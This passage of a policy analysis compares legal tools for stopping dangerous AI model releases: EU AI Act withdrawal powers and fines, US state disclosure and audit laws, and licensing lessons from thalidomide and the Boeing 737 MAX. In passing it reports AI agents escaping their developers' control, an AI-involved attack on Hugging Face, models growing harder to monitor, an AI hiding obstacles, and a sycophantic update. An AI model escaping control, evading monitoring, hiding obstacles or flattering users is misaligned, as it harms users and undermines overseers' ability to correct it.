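| EU AI Act, Article 92 | That information isn't enough, or a model may pose a systemic risk | Test the model | Same | Same |
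| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission considers a measure necessary and appropriate | Request safeguards, restricted sales, withdrawal or recall | Same | Same |
| California SB 1047, section 22603 | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Ban on release and on most internal use | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeats | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | A new model or a serious incident | Disclosure | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
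| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Ban on release, plus annual audits | $10 million, $30 million for repeats | Amended before it took effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | A new model or a serious incident | Disclosure | $1 million, $3 million for repeats | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company counts as a large frontier developer | Disclosure, plus annual audits | A civil penalty, with a separate limit for repeats | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
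| California SB 813 | A developer applies voluntarily | Certification by a private body | None for staying out | Proposed in 2025 |

### How the Commission could take a model off the market

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, apply to those with "systemic risk". These are highly capable models that could seriously affect public health, safety or society across the EU. Their developers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find, according to *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of that part of the Act. Developers must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

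The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* give the official text of its powers, which it could use in this order:

1. The Commission requests documents and information from the developer.
2. If the answers don't settle whether the developer is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
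3. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. It must give its reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusing.
4. Before requesting any changes, the AI Office may discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case.
5. Otherwise the Commission can request safeguards, if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also request that the developer restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.
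6. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, hears its response and can then fine it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission set out the details of evaluations and fines in a separate regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation covers how experts are chosen, how a developer can see the case against it, and how long the Commission has to act.

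The Act requires serious and substantiated concern for a safeguards request but not for a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate" even though it is the harsher measure. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, since a company could lose billions.

It is less clear whether the Commission can act before a release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Yet developers must assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model with systemic risk. One way to reconcile these provisions is to read the Act as covering the development of models that a company sells, but not models it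 never sells. On that reading, the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack might be exempt, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, would not be.

None of these articles requires a developer to get permission before launching a model. If the Commission learns of a danger only from the launch, it can at best shorten the time the model is on sale.

The Commission also has no power outside the EU. If OpenAI withdrew a model from the EU but kept selling it elsewhere, a criminal outside the EU could still use it to attack a European hospital. Withdrawal would protect Europeans better against harms to the model's own users, such as bad advice or damaged files.

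### What a 3% fine would change

Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales (0.03 × 365 ≈ 11). For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's annualised revenue in September 2026, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The developer in the release calculation also expected to gain $1.5 billion from releasing a model with a 1% risk of disaster, so the fine would at most cancel out the gain, and only if the Commission was certain to impose it in full.

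The real limit could be lower, because the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year. The faster a company grows, the smaller the maximum fine is relative to its current sales. A company that had a turnover of $20 billion last year and now sells at a rate of $50 billion a year would face a fine of at most $0.6 billion, or just over four days of current sales.

The fine seems more likely to deter a release when delay costs the company less. OpenAI's seven weeks without GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost it about $0.35 billion. A $0.6 billion fine would outweigh that cost if the company thought the chance of having to pay in full was above 58%. For a $1.5 billion fine, the chance would only have to be above 23%.

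A request to withdraw a model that is already selling well would be harder to enforce. The Act lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal, but the penalty it provides for refusing is a fine, which could cost the company less than complying. Suppose a company with a turnover of $50 billion makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, and withdrawing its best model would lose it a third of those sales, or about $3.3 billion a year. A single $1.5 billion fine would then be cheaper than a withdrawal of more than about five months. The Commission could presumably bring another case if the company kept refusing, and large companies have other reasons not to defy a regulator openly, such as customers who don't want to use a product that may be unlawful.

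### What the Commission did in its first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office also asked how the largest companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored those models after launch.

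The escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents then became the Commission's first serious case, according to Euronews' October article *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies more questions. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

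Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing. This is a serious problem because the Act relies on developers to report their own accidents.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources argued that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemptions. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. There was no public sign of an evaluation, a requested withdrawal or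 a fine.

The Future Society, other campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to removing models from the market. According to Uuk, they complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check evaluation results and how much computing power companies use.

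Most developers try to show compliance through a code of practice. Its signatories set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and use them to decide whether to proceed with a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code. This resembles a company's own safety framework, except that the Commission can question how the developer applied its criteria and must consider the developer's commitments when setting a fine.

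### How two American bans disappeared

California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack or crime, or comparably grave harm. The ban would also have covered using the model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. It would therefore have restricted a company that cancelled a dangerous model's release but used it on its own code.

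The developer would first have judged whether the risk was unreasonable. California's attorney general could then have sued, and a judge could have ordered the company to stop. A bad test result and an executive's decision to ignore it would both have been important evidence. But "unreasonable" is vague. A jury might find a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster plainly unreasonable, but the company's lawyers would argue that the tests couldn't support any such number.

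California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, while smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and protects employees who report dangers. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version of SB 53.

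Amendments also weakened SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Another amendment limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so developers don't have to report near misses in those categories.

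California's SB 53 has one useful provision that applies before a model is released. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill. The summaries are confidential, so officials might learn of a danger that the public can't see. But SB 53 gives them no power to stop the company from using the model.

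SB 53 also lets the attorney general seek a penalty if a developer breaks its published framework, though the developer can rewrite the framework first.

The RAISE Act, which New York's lawmakers passed in 2025, included a ban similar to California's. The act would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required an annual independent audit. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version removed both the ban and the audit requirement.

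Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. They let a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could ask for more informative reports, but a court would probably not let it restore a ban that lawmakers had deliberately removed.

Some of New York's remaining rules are stricter than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares a version of the act with California's SB 53. That version gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death. Faster reports help officials warn possible victims, but an incident report usually arrives after something has gone wrong.

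### What an audit can and can't do

Illinois requires the audits that New York dropped. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, made Illinois the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must also let employees raise concerns anonymously and send them monthly updates on how those concerns are being handled.

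These audits could catch a company that claimed to have run a test it skipped, or that ignored its own threshold. But the auditor checks whether the company meets its obligations, not whether a model is safe, so a company with weak thresholds could still comply fully.

A yearly audit is also slow compared with the pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November, so an auditor might find a fault in a model's approval after the company had replaced the model. The finding could still improve the next release decision, especially if customers read the report, but it would come too late to stop the original launch.

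SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers that met their safety standards. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits, but a developer could decline certification and still release its model. The scheme would also need strong oversight, because a certifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient with them.

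State laws can have national effects because developers usually prefer one set of procedures for the whole country. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market. A ban on release in those states would therefore be expensive for developers to ignore. But none of the three has such a ban, so their laws mainly require disclosure across a large share of the market.

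### What the federal government can do

The US government has shown that it can take a frontier model off the market quickly. Its export control order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for 19 days. But export controls mainly restrict foreigners' access to a technology, so they are poorly suited to a model that is just as dangerous when Americans use it.

The US federal government's main agreement with developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed what they called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

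An outside auditor who reports to a board committee could make it harder for executives to hide a bad result. But the accord is not legally enforceable. A company that released a model against its auditor's advice would be embarrassed and might anger the president, but it would face no penalty under the accord. The accord's value depends on whether companies publish enough for outsiders to notice when they ignore an auditor.

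The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair and deceptive business practices. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. If a company told customers that a model had passed a safety test when it had failed, the FTC could treat this as deception and seek an order restricting the company's later conduct. But the FTC doesn't approve models before launch, and a developer that openly admitted a danger would be harder to accuse of deception.

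### The attempt to override state laws

While states were passing these laws, the Trump administration was trying to limit them. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the FTC voted to seek comments on a draft statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the FTC lacks that authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

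These steps can discourage a state even if they don't invalidate its laws. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

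Only a new act of Congress could settle whether states can keep their own AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. A year later, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

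Those are the main requirements of the surviving state laws. A ban on releasing dangerous models doesn't clearly fall within any of the three areas, so a state might still pass one, though courts could read the section more broadly. In November, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed turning it into a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of that month that the full new text wasn't yet public.

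Companies have a reasonable case for a single national rule, because 50 different definitions and reporting forms would add cost without making anyone much safer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Its head, Matt Schruers, said at a debate in December that the aim was a consistent standard, not an override for its own sake (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

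Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. These results make Congress less likely to pass a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws. A federal ban on dangerous releases is still not guaranteed, because Trump can veto bills and many Democrats may also prefer disclosure rules to a ban.

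### Objections to a legal ban

Critics of a ban can argue that AI tests are too uncertain to justify one, and that a government may misread the results. The order against Fable is an example of such a misreading, if Anthropic is right that the finding behind it was minor.

But a ban can be worthwhile even if the test is usually wrong. Suppose ten models fail a test. Nine are harmless, and the tenth has a 10% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. Holding back all ten prevents $50 billion of expected harm. If releasing each model promptly is worth $2 billion to its developer and $3 billion to its users, the ban also costs $50 billion, so it breaks even. A short hold while someone checks the result would cost much less. If the disaster would instead cause $5 billion of damage, the same test would be far too inaccurate to justify a ban.

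Lawmakers are more willing to ban an AI system when its purpose is obvious. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that an EU ban on systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. A model that finds software flaws is harder to ban because the skill that makes it dangerous also makes it useful to security teams.

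A ban based on test results also gives a developer a reason to test badly. This is a strong argument against relying on the company's own tests, but a weaker one against a ban backed by outside testing. The Commission can examine models itself, which could reduce the problem if it had enough skilled staff.

Whether a country falls behind others by blocking its own companies' releases depends on where the rule applies. The AI Act covers any company that sells a model in the EU, so an American or Chinese developer can't gain an advantage there by avoiding European rules. An American ban would also stop domestic rivals from taking a cautious developer's customers, which would remove one of the main reasons to release a model.

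Foreign rivals would remain. If the best Chinese models are about four months behind, as Epoch AI estimates for freely downloadable ones, American companies could hold a model back for a few weeks and stay ahead, but probably not for a year. A long ban would therefore need either a very serious danger or similar rules abroad. The EU is seeking such rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but Uuk notes that it had so far failed to persuade Trump.

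Foreign governments can also put pressure on a regulator. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg warned that formal investigations could raise tensions. A commissioner deciding whether to withdraw an American model may have to consider the risk of tariffs as well as the evidence. An outside authority can therefore have reasons to allow a release even though it doesn't share the developer's financial interest in it.

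The best-supported objection is that regulators are slow. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. More than four months later, the Commission was still assessing written answers, and OpenAI had since released two new flagship models. The Commission's powers were new, so some delay was unavoidable. But downloadable models take about four months to catch up, so a decision at this speed could come too late for withdrawing the original model to achieve much.

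Part of the delay comes from protections that companies reasonably want, such as the right to see the evidence and reply to it. In *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the industry group CCIA Europe asked for "significant improvements" to the draft procedure. The American export order came much faster, three days after Fable's launch, but Anthropic got no detailed explanation.

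A law could combine speed with a fair hearing by letting an authority suspend a release for a few weeks while it examines the evidence, then requiring it to justify any longer ban. The authority would still need to see the test results before the launch. Otherwise the developer could sell the model while the authority finds out what the model can do.

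## Licensing: drug approval and the Boeing 737 MAX as precedents

Under a licensing system, a company can't sell a product until an authority has approved it. Under the European and American AI laws of 2026, a developer can launch a model without permission, and any authority that objects has to make its case afterwards.

The two systems give different results when the evidence is unclear, because they place the burden of proof on different parties. Suppose the law sets the highest acceptable risk of disaster at 0.4%, and the best tests show only that a new model's risk is between 0.1% and 3%. If an authority has to prove that the risk is too high, the developer can release the model, because the risk might be as low as 0.1%. If the developer has to prove that the risk is low enough, the model has to wait, because the risk might be as high as 3%.

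The United States requires approval for drugs and airliners. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept the sedative thalidomide off the market in 1960 and 1961, although it had very little evidence that the drug was harmful. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, although people at Boeing knew of problems with the plane's flight-control software.

### How Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide

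In September 1960, an American company, Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The drug had been on sale in Europe since about 1957. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. In recollections the FDA later published, she says her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a beginner.

The FDA had 60 days to respond. If it raised no objection, Merrell could start selling the drug, even if officials had forgotten about the application. But if a reviewer found the application incomplete and listed what was missing, the drug stayed off the market. A chemist, a pharmacologist and Kelsey each examined the application, and an objection from any one of them was enough to block the sale.

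Accounts differ on who had the burden of proof. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* says Kelsey had to prove the drug unsafe to deny the application, and her obituary in The Independent also puts the burden on the FDA. But the FDA's short biography *Frances Oldham Kelsey* says manufacturers had to provide evidence of safety. Both may be right. A final refusal might have required proof of danger, but Kelsey could keep finding the application incomplete without that proof, and Merrell couldn't sell the drug in the meantime.

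Frances Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide caused birth defects. Her first objection was that Merrell's roughly thirty reports from doctors were mostly testimonials. The drug seemed almost harmless to animals, but this was not very reassuring because they absorbed it poorly. Then, in early 1961, she read a letter in the British Medical Journal about painful nerve damage in people who had taken thalidomide for a long time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but hadn't mentioned it in several phone calls.

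Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves, up to nine months of exposure might harm a fetus. In earlier research, she had found that rabbit embryos couldn't break down quinine, a malaria drug, the way adult rabbits could. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy. It offered to add a warning to the label but was unwilling to do a longer study.

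Merrell wanted thalidomide on sale by Christmas, when sedatives sold best. It had missed Christmas 1960 and was about to miss Christmas 1961. In September 1961, it brought in researchers who had worked on the drug to argue its case. They criticised the FDA until someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, and it became clear that nobody had the data to answer.

On 30 November 1961, Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Kelsey admits she was very surprised. She had helped keep the drug off the market for almost 15 months on what she calls "theoretical grounds".

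However, the FDA had controlled only sales. Merrell had already supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research, and had told some of them not to bother much about keeping records. The FDA had known of only thirty or forty of these doctors. It eventually linked ten cases of severe limb defects in the United States to Merrell's supplies, and at least seven more to thalidomide obtained abroad.

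Congress had been arguing over stricter drug laws for five or six years when the thalidomide story broke, and it then passed the 1962 amendments almost immediately. Together with regulations issued the following year, the amendments required companies to send the FDA safety evidence before testing a drug on people, to say which doctors were testing it, and to report alarming side effects immediately. Patients had to consent to taking an unapproved drug, and companies had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. The new rules still had gaps. Kelsey recalls that another drug, DMSO, later spread widely among doctors, and the FDA again found out afterwards.

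### How the 737 MAX got its certificate

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions. MCAS could activate based on a single sensor's reading, so one faulty sensor could send the plane towards the ground while the pilots, most of whom didn't know MCAS existed, fought to pull it up.

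*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, shows how much Boeing employees knew about the aircraft's dangers. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so its judgements are partly political, but it relies heavily on Boeing's own documents.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Two years later, one employee asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS.

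In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

The FAA had delegated part of the certification to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency's interests. Four of them knew about the ten-second simulator result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

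The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty reading had triggered MCAS. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the EU and Canada had acted.

In 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government. It alleged that Boeing had not adequately explained MCAS to the FAA group evaluating the plane, according to JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy* (2021). Boeing avoided a trial by agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion. NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe* reports that $1.77 billion of this was compensation for airlines and $500 million for victims'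 families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken this agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that a new agreement let Boeing avoid prosecution by paying or investing another $1.1 billion. In March 2026, it adds, an appeals court refused to reopen the case. About $455 million of the $1.1 billion was for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

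### Why the FDA held firm and the FAA didn't

| | Thalidomide | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to provide the evidence? | Merrell, as long as a reviewer kept objecting | Boeing |
| Who employed the examiners? | The FDA | The FAA and Boeing |
| Did the examiners see the company's internal findings? | Only some of them | Boeing's staff did, but FAA officials missed important ones |
| What did delay cost the examiners? | Complaints and phone calls, but no income | Possible trouble with their employer, for those at Boeing |

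The burden of proof can't explain the difference by itself, because Boeing also needed approval before it could sell the plane. Access to internal findings can't explain it either, because Kelsey knew less about thalidomide than Merrell did, while some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew exactly what had happened in the simulator.

Independence from the company seems to have mattered more than evidence of danger. Kelsey could treat missing evidence as a reason to wait, and Merrell's lost Christmas sales didn't affect her salary. Boeing's employees had the evidence but worked for the company that would pay for any delay.

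An independent examiner still has to know what to ask. Every new drug raises the question of safety in pregnancy, so Kelsey didn't need Merrell to suggest it. FAA officials had less reason to ask about a redesign they didn't know about. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer argues that if Boeing had been open with the FAA, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. He is not neutral, but his clients persuaded a court that Boeing's deception had directly harmed the people who died.

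Boeing did not have to give the FAA the simulator result, and the committee says that not all of the omissions by Boeing employees broke the rules. An AI licensing law should therefore require developers to report every serious test failure, whether or not an examiner asks.

Two famous cases can't show how often licensing works. In 1960 the FDA had only about a dozen medical reviewers, some of them part-time, and paid them so little that they often left for drug companies. A more trusting reviewer might well have approved thalidomide. The House committee acknowledges that flying had become much safer in the two decades before the MAX crashes, so the crashes don't prove that aircraft certification is useless.

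### What an AI licence could cover

Markus Anderljung and colleagues described an early version of AI licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They thought licensing might be too burdensome for the models of the time, but could become justified if models began to pose severe enough risks to public safety. Developers would then need a licence to deploy a new frontier model widely, and would keep the licence only while they met safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that development might need a licence too, since someone could steal or leak a model before deployment.

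By late 2026, models such as Astra and Mythos 5 had arguably met that condition.

A deployment licence would have covered Astra and Fable 5, but not the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A development licence could cover such a model, but there is nothing to test before training starts, so the authority would have to examine the developer's precautions, such as its security, monitoring and rules for stopping a run.

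The drug rules of the early 1960s suggest a way to combine the two. A developer could submit its precautions before a large training run, report alarming behaviour during it, and get full approval before selling the model. This would be slower than a single check, but would give the authority months to learn about the model before the company had committed to a launch date.

An authority could also license the developer itself, which would mean less paperwork for a company that releases several models a year. But suspending that licence could take the company's harmless products off the market along with the dangerous one, so officials would hesitate to do it.

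Any of these schemes needs a definition of a new model. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of a plane first certified in 1967, and Boeing's staff had a reason to make MCAS sound like a small change. AI developers would have the same reason to call a new model an update. OpenAI expected the sycophantic GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle. An authority could reduce this problem by requiring a new review whenever test results changed by more than a set amount, whatever the developer called the new version.

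### What the developer would have to show

Under the 2023 proposal, a developer would get a licence by complying with safety standards. Companies can prepare to meet standards, and officials can apply them consistently. But Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The House committee took two crashes of a compliant plane as evidence that the rules were inadequate. AI standards would probably have more gaps, because the technology is newer and changes faster.

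The alternative is to require the developer to show that the model is safe enough, regardless of what the standards require. AI tests are too immature for a strict version of this rule. If even finding no danger in a test is weak evidence of safety, an authority that demanded proof that the risk was below 0.4% would in effect ban every advanced model.

Kelsey's approach was more practical. She asked Merrell for specific evidence that a careful company should have had, such as case histories of women who had taken thalidomide throughout pregnancy, rather than proof that the drug was safe in every respect. An AI examiner could similarly have asked for Apollo's tests on the final version of Claude Opus 4, or for the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's score on hiding obstacles. Neither request depends on better science, and both companies could probably have answered within weeks.

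This approach gives examiners a lot of discretion, and an overcautious one could always think of another test. The law could require the authority to list all its questions early in the review and add more only if new evidence appeared. Kelsey's FDA had an informal version of this rule. She says it wasn't considered sporting to save up an objection until the 60 days had almost run out.

### Why the bills of 2026 are not licences

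The main American proposals of 2026 would increase scrutiny of developers without making them wait for permission. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits by independent organisations, which the Commerce Department would oversee. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* adds that the draft covered incident reports and whistleblower protections.

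Two bills followed in July. According to Benedetto and Lewis (2026) in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, the FRONTIER Act would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. A shutdown switch could shorten a disaster, but only after somebody notices that something is wrong.

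Anthropic's draft bill comes closer to controlling releases. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing an October Politico report, says the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order blocking the model.

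This puts the burden of proof on the government. Kelsey could not have stopped thalidomide under a similar rule, because in 1961 she had reports of nerve damage and a reasonable question about the drug's safety in pregnancy, but no evidence of an imminent disaster. A developer's lawyers could also argue that a disaster with a 1% chance of happening isn't imminent, however large it would be.

The export control order in June gives Anthropic a reasonable motive for asking for a high bar. A judge would at least make officials explain themselves. But a law could protect companies from arbitrary orders without letting every doubtful model go on sale. For example, it could let a developer appeal to a judge if the authority refused a licence.

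### Who pays the examiner

Under Anthropic's draft, AI companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Independent evaluators would be less exposed to pressure than Boeing's own employees were. But an evaluator that objects to a launch may not get the next contract, even if the developer pays in full for this one. It would be safer for developers to pay the authority and let it choose the evaluator.

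Even government examiners can come to serve the companies they oversee, which is known as regulatory capture. The House committee thought this had happened at the FAA, where managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

AI licensing would be vulnerable to the same problem, because frontier developers employ many of the people who understand their models best. An authority that couldn't hire enough experts would have to rely on the developers' staff, as the FAA relied on Boeing's. A licensing authority would need to pay competitive salaries and limit how soon an examiner could join a company whose models they had reviewed.

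Licensing could also benefit large companies by keeping smaller ones out. A $20 million review would cost 0.04% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion, but 20% for one with $100 million. Limiting licences to the most capable models would spare most small companies, since few of them can afford to train such models. A small company that did train one would still need a review, because its model could do just as much damage.

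### The cost of waiting

Delaying a release can also do harm. A model that finds software flaws can help hospitals fix them, and every month of review postpones that benefit. Examiners may give the harm from delay too little weight, because the public can identify the victims of a dangerous product that examiners approved but rarely the people a delayed product would have helped.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. If each had needed a 60-day review after it was finished, customers would have had the first model for only about two weeks before the second was ready for review. Starting the review during training would shorten the delay. The authority could also let vetted defenders use a model while the review continued, though thalidomide shows why it would need to know exactly who had access.

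The law also has to say what happens if the authority misses its deadline. In 1960, a drug was approved automatically if the FDA missed its deadline, and Kelsey had heard that the agency once let one through this way by accident. If a missed deadline means refusal instead, an understaffed office can block a safe model for months. Refusal still seems the better default for models that cross a danger threshold in testing, provided the developer can ask a court to make the authority decide.

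### Models from abroad

A licence for sales in the United States would cover foreign companies that sell there, but an American could still download a model whose weights somebody had published abroad. Drug licensing had a similar loophole, since people brought thalidomide home from overseas. But a pill mainly harms the person who takes it and their unborn child, so keeping thalidomide out of American pharmacies protected most Americans.

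A national AI licence, like an EU withdrawal order, would protect less against attacks from abroad, but it could stop an American developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

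## Liability: the ChatGPT death lawsuits and the limits of damages

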